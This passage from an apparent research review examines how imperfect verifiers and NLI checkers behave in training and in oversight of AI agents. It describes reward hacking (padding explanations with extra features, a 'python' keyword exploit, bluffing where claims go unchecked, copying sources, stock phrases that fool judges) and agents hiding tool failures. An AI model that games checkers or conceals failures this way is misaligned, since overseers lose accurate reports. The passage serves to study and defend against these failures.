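| 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

The last reward checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. Naming every feature always passes, and the model learned to name more of them. In one late example, it named eight when three were enough.

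Random errors of 15% per feature did about as much damage, partly because an error in any of ten features can spoil the score. But the reward also stayed low, so the researchers could have seen that something was wrong. With padding, the reward was nearly perfect while the explanations got worse.

The missing rule did little harm because the reward still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The language model also ranked them well, though this was a single run.

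In 10 further runs with other software and model settings, the padding reward always left the model worse than the exact score did. The difference was statistically clear in 7 of them, but it was much smaller than in the original experiment, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Padding should also work on entailment checks when a model chooses its own evidence. If three sentences support a claim, adding ten irrelevant ones doesn't change that. Rewarding a research agent only for citing evidence that supports its claims therefore gives it no incentive to cite precisely.

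### When reward rises and correctness falls

The reward alone can't show whether a model is improving, because accepted errors receive the same reward as accepted correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts half of a model's answers and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are both accepted and correct. After training, the checker accepts 80%. If 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has risen to 48%. If 55% are wrong, that share has fallen to 36%, although the reward is the same in both cases.

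Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). It falls when

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from accepting more answers. The condition depends only on which answers the checker accepts, so it applies equally when the checker is an NLI model. Allowing for false alarms adds another term.

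In a simple simulation, the effect of training depended heavily on the starting value of q. Correctness rose during training when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. These thresholds won't hold in general, but the pattern suggests that hard tasks are riskier for training too, because they start with more errors among the accepted answers.

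Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The same answers and verdicts could occur in a case where all the accepted answers are correct and in a case where some are wrong. The training record would be identical in both, so a monitor that reads only this record can't tell them apart.

In their language model experiment, a small model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers used true labels for about a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. The hint made cheating unusually easy, and the model had seen examples of such cheating before this training,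 so the experiment shows how extreme the problem can become but not how common it is.

### Why random mistakes often do little harm

Training with noisy rewards often still improves models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct.

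The checker from the selection example passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so in training a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.05. If the errors are random, this difference of 0.85 keeps pushing the model toward correct answers, even when they are rare. Training requires only that correct answers earn more on average, so it can work even when most accepted answers are wrong and selection fails. Learning is still slower when correct answers are rare, because the model seldom produces one to learn from.

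Random errors can still do harm. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards. An improvement under noisy rewards also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the checker. When Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely random rewards, its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test and with other model families. One possible reason is that the model had already seen the older test.

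Training can fail when the checker's mistakes depend on something the model can control. For a set of arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues added a rule that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A similar rule that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the trick brought too little reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

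*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a case where the wrong answer is always rewarded. A model reads a program and either calls it correct, which earns a fixed reward b without a check, or calls it buggy and gives an input that should make it fail, which earns r if a test confirms the failure. If the model's inputs cause a failure with probability p, the honest answer on a buggy program earns pr on average. In experiments with programs, logic problems and school math, no run that began with pr above b ended with the model bluffing.

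Another experiment compared a real checker with a lottery whose rewards were initially as high as the checker's. On one set of logic problems, with pr at 95% of b, all four runs with the checker recovered from an early rise in bluffing, while all four with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. The checker's rewards rose as the model's honest answers improved, but the lottery's did not.

The same calculation applies to a fact checker that gives partial credit for claims it can't settle. Suppose it gives 0.5 for these and 1 for a supported claim. A model whose precise claims pass less than half the time will score higher by making claims that nobody can check. Giving no credit for unsettled claims removes this incentive, but it penalizes true claims when the search fails to find the evidence.

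### What a model could exploit in an entailment checker

Many known mistakes of entailment checkers depend on wording, which the model controls. For example, Hobbs and Hinson's system rejected more supported claims in summaries that paraphrased heavily. A model trained against such a checker could get a higher reward by copying the source, even if its paraphrases were accurate. It could also leave out details or change the order of events, since neither lowers a score that comes from checking each claim separately.

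An agent may influence the source as well as the claim. If the checker treats the agent's earlier statements as evidence, the agent can be rewarded for repeating them. A summarizer can't change the article it summarizes, so the fairly good results of Roit and colleagues may not carry over to agents.

Some tricks that work on prompted judges may fail against an NLI classifier. In one case in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with certain stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' study of math checkers, a model learned to fool a checker that writes out its verdict but not one that only classifies answers. This result is encouraging for NLI classifiers, but it comes from one study of math answers. A checker that resists meaningless phrases may also still be fooled by copying or omission.

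## What can automated oversight rely on these checkers for?

Suppose a research agent writes a report on why a town library is losing visitors, and a checker passes all 300 of the report's claims. An overseer, the person or program that decides whether to use the report, needs five premises to conclude from this that the report can be trusted.

| Premise | Main objection | What an overseer could notice |
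|---|---|---|
| The checker received every consequential claim. | The extraction step can drop a claim, and a missing fact never becomes one. | Dropped claims, by comparing the list with the report. Noticing a missing fact takes knowledge of the topic. |
| The evidence is authentic and sufficient. | A false or outdated page can fully support a false claim. | Dead links and sources that disagree, but not a false page that nothing contradicts. |
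| The verdicts are accurate. | Even a low rate of false acceptance leaves errors in a long report. | False alarms, by reading the flagged claims. Finding false acceptances means rereading claims that passed. |
| The claims together preserve the meaning of the whole. | Supported claims can mislead through their order, emphasis or wording. | Some distortions, by reading the whole report beside its sources. |
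| The checker stays accurate when someone uses it to train or select a model. | Training and selection favor outputs that exploit the checker's mistakes. | Changes in length or style, and a rising pass rate that new human labels don't match. |

Reviewing the claims a checker flags reveals its false alarms but not the wrong claims it accepts. To estimate how common those are, people have to check a random sample of the claims that passed. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed claims are wrong. If they check only 30 and find none, the limit is about 10%. Even at 1%, a report with 300 passed claims would contain three wrong ones on average. The estimate holds only for the same checker and the same kind of report.

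Forged evidence is harder to detect by sampling, because the people who check the sample may trust the same page. Misleading documents lead research agents to false conclusions, according to *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026). In the paper's search-based check, a judge looks up each document's central claim and rejects the document only if neither the search nor the judge's memory confirms the claim. This could catch an isolated forgery, but probably not a false claim that several sites repeat.

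For the last premise, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be accurate, to take far less work than producing an answer, and to remain accurate when a model trains against it. The paper argues that such verifiers exist only in formal domains, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. In its simulation, selecting the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates achieved half the gain of a perfect verifier when the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Training against an imperfect verifier can even lower true quality.

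### Three positions on what to build

There are three main positions on how to oversee models despite these limits:

- Cheap checkers are good enough as a first screen, because a person or a stronger model can examine what they flag.
- Capable generators need verifier agents of similar ability, because weaker checkers miss the errors that capable models make.
- Rules and execution should check an agent's behavior wherever possible, because running a test or searching a log doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

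The main reason to screen is cost. Checking all 300 claims with DeepFact-Eval would cost about $350. If a cheap checker flagged 10% of them, checking only those with DeepFact-Eval would cost about $35. Flags can also point readers to the most likely errors, as PremiseCheck's did.

But the agent never examines an error that the screen passes. If the screen catches 70% of wrong claims and the agent catches 90% of those it receives, together they catch 63% of all wrong claims. A screen therefore works well for deciding what to read first, but it is a poor basis for skipping the claims it passes when a single error would be serious.

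The argument for capable verifiers is based on how errors change as models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined why checkers catch fewer of a stronger model's wrong answers. They found that weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while stronger models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the solution, so the result looks sound.

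A larger checker didn't solve this problem. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. But neither checker had tools, and both are old by late-2026 standards.

### A model that checks its own work

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well a model can verify its own answers when it has tools and a fresh context, meaning no memory of writing the answer. This matters for the strongest models because there is no stronger model to check them.

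The generator first attempts a task ten times. One copy of the model then investigates the claims on which the attempts differ, and another looks for errors in the claims they share. Both can open the task's files, run code and redo calculations, but neither has access to the right answers. A third copy reads their findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

For example, suppose the task is to find a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give $100 million, based on a draft report, and a third gives $120 million, based on the final report. The first investigator finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second finds that all three attempts have the wrong currency, because the figures are in euros.

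The table shows average scores on five sets of office, spreadsheet and coding tasks. The sets use different scales, so the averages are not percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Attempt chosen by a verifier with tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Attempt chosen by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
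| VeriHarness with corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, according to the graders | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained more than 6 points with both models, so a model can find some of its own errors. About half of the gain from selection came from access to the files, and the rest came from the procedure and a library of written instructions on what to check. Choosing among the ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and making corrections cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of generating the attempts.

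Shared errors are the main weakness of using agreement between repeated attempts as a check. On one set of professional tasks, all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on 917 items, and the graders marked the shared answer wrong on 34% of them. Some of these errors were omissions, because the analysis also counted it as agreement when all ten answers left something out. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

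Selecting among the attempts gained 6.1 points over the average attempt on tasks where the answers differed and 0.6 points where they agreed. Selection can't help much when every attempt gives the same wrong answer, so only the correction step can fix that error. With corrections, the investigator of shared claims raised Claude's average by 3 points on its own.

That investigator never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it also let shared errors through. In about 70% of these cases, it checked an intermediate result that was correct, and the mistake came in a later step. Zhang and colleagues also had the model write new checking instructions after reading about its failures on practice tasks. In two separate experiments, it wrote an instruction not to treat a matching recalculation as confirmation. An overseer likewise shouldn't treat agreement between a model and its own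 verifier as confirmation.

### Rules for the record of an agent's actions

In *AgentLTL*, someone writes rules about an agent's tool calls, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation", and a program tests the record of calls against them without needing a language model. The program can block a forbidden call before it happens. It must wait until the run ends to test whether a required step is missing, because the agent might still take it.

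Following the rules doesn't guarantee a right answer. On arithmetic tasks with a prescribed procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% correctly with an average compliance score of 0.74 out of 1. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87, but answered only 43% correctly.

AgentLTL can also require every entity in an answer to appear in earlier tool results. The test used questions about where 16 Python projects define certain functions and classes. An answer passed if every file path, function name and other identifier in it matched something in the files the agent had opened.

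The rule was a poor guide to correctness. Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma 4 31B each answered about half the questions correctly under the ordinary prompt, but none of those correct answers passed. An answer failed if the agent had seen the right path in a folder listing without opening the file. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, 7% of answers that passed were correct, compared with 16% of those that failed. Many wrong answers passed because they named a real file that the agent had opened, although the function was defined elsewhere.

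Refusals also pass, because an answer with no entities has nothing to check. When the models were instructed to refuse unless they had read the evidence, refusals made up 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passes and 71% of Gemma's. Counting refusals as passes can be acceptable for safety, but it makes the pass rate a misleading measure of useful work.

The rule tests only where a name came from, so a language model or person still has to judge whether the file supports the answer. A judge that read the full record accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. AgentLTL's logic also can't express some properties that depend on comparing several possible runs, such as whether parallel tool calls interfere with each other. In real use, people who know the work would have to write the rules, and the program can't detect a missing rule.

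### Small questions combined by logic

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer small factual questions and a program to combine the answers. The language model first turns the user's request into conditions, then extracts the relevant facts from the agent's record. The verification language Dafny and the solver Z3 then test whether the conditions hold.

For example, a user has $800 for a trip to Paris and wants the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The plan meets the budget condition but not the date condition, so it fails.

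The table shows accuracy on three tests, averaged over records from seven agent models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in every column.

| Test | Plain prompted judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behavior | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| User requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deception about failed tasks | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues report that FormalJudge improves on prompted judges by an average of 16.6%. The large gain on deception is partly due to the test's design. The researchers gave agents broken tools or irrelevant files and labeled a record deceptive if the agent presented an answer without admitting the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules closely matches this definition, since it flags a record if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing a problem. The labels for the other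 two tests came at least partly from Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so the judge and the labels may share mistakes.

The prepared questions probably explain more of the gain than the formal logic does. Once the model has answered that a tool failed and that the agent disclosed nothing, an ordinary program can combine those answers correctly. FormalJudge had 15 prepared questions for the deception test, while the judge that wrote Python checks had to devise its own test from three general hints.

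FormalJudge can check a requirement only after it has been broken into conditions, and some requirements, such as giving a fair overall impression, are hard to break up this way. It relies on a language model's judgment to write the conditions and extract the facts, and Zhou, Sheng and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two steps. Only the solver is immune to persuasion, although they describe the whole system that way. A misleading final message could still persuade the language model that the agent had disclosed a problem.

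### Is checking easier than generating?

Much of the hope for automated oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that this holds for logical problems because a model has to find a sequence of steps that leads to the answer, while a checker only has to confirm that each proposed step is valid. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the stronger claim that academic research, including research on AI alignment, is also easier to evaluate than to produce.

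The idea works well for some web searches. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are hard to find. One question asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about other games in the series. Finding the game takes a long search, but checking a suggested title only requires looking up each clue.

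The open-weight model GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to answer a BrowseComp question and 18 to check an answer. On a sample of 100 questions, a majority vote over eight attempts was right 35.7% of the time. Making 24 more attempts took about 560 extra calls per question and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Checking the original eight took about 100 extra calls and raised accuracy to 45%. The advantage of checking almost disappeared on easier questions. On GAIA, a more general question set, the model K2 used 6.2 calls to answer and 5.8 to check.

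A research report rarely comes with a list of clues to check. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) notes that open-ended research has no single correct answer or method. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that checks built for BrowseComp's short answers don't transfer to long reports with many claims.

There are also problems for which checking a solution is harder in principle than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of computer programs that eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. The essay argues that people who cite computer science to claim that checking is easier are often thinking of a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check.

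An overseer can partly avoid this difficulty by requiring work in a form that is easier to check. For example, it could reject any program that comes without a proof that it stops, or require a research agent to supply its data, its code and the exact passage behind each claim. This makes it easier to check what the agent reports, but not whether it left something out.

Claims that something doesn't exist are hard to check for the same reason. One document can show that a safety study exists, but showing that none exists requires searching everything relevant. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues note that writing code can be much easier than proving it has no security flaws.

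Checking can also require the same skill as the original work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. It adds that reviewing someone else's 200-line script can take more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that model checkers often solve a math problem themselves and compare their result with the one they are checking. On hard problems, when checkers wrongly rejected a correct answer, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

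The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at checking plain facts than at generating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions and another that found cases where models generated better than they checked, but it argues that neither result disproves a general advantage for checking. A model that doesn't know a fact may be no better at recognizing it than at producing it, but a search can supply evidence the model doesn't remember.

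Leike's claim is therefore most plausible for the parts of research that someone can rerun or look up, and least plausible for judgments about what matters, which methods suit the question and what is missing.

### Which check suits which error

Those judgments fall mostly to human reviewers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) says a full review requires identifying the central claims, finding the evidence for each, and recovering the author's unstated assumptions. Reviewers also have to decide whether the methods suit the question and keep track of limitations and contradictions. People can't do all of this for every output, and even the specialists who audited research reports missed many planted errors when they worked alone.

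The table gives a sensible first check for each kind of error, along with an error that the check can miss.

| Kind of error | First check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A detail differs from a known source | Entailment | A mistake in the source |
| A tool result doesn't support the agent's statement | Entailment, with the full record as the source | A result that is out of date |
| A source is false or outdated | Search for independent sources | A false claim that many sites repeat |
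| A citation is invented | Search, starting with the cited link | A real page that doesn't support the claim |
| A total, unit or growth rate is wrong | Recomputation from the original data | Wrong data or the wrong definition |
| The agent says its code works, but it doesn't | Recomputation, by running the tests again | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| The agent skips a required step or makes a forbidden call | Trace rules | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
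| An answer names something that no tool returned | Trace rules | A false statement about something real |
| An important fact is missing | Human review, with a list of facts from the source | A fact missing from the source too |
| The order or emphasis misleads | Human review of the whole text | Distortions that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to notice |
| The method doesn't suit the question | Human review by a specialist | Assumptions that the specialist shares |
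| The generator and its verifier make the same mistake | Human review of a random sample of passed claims | Rare errors outside the sample |
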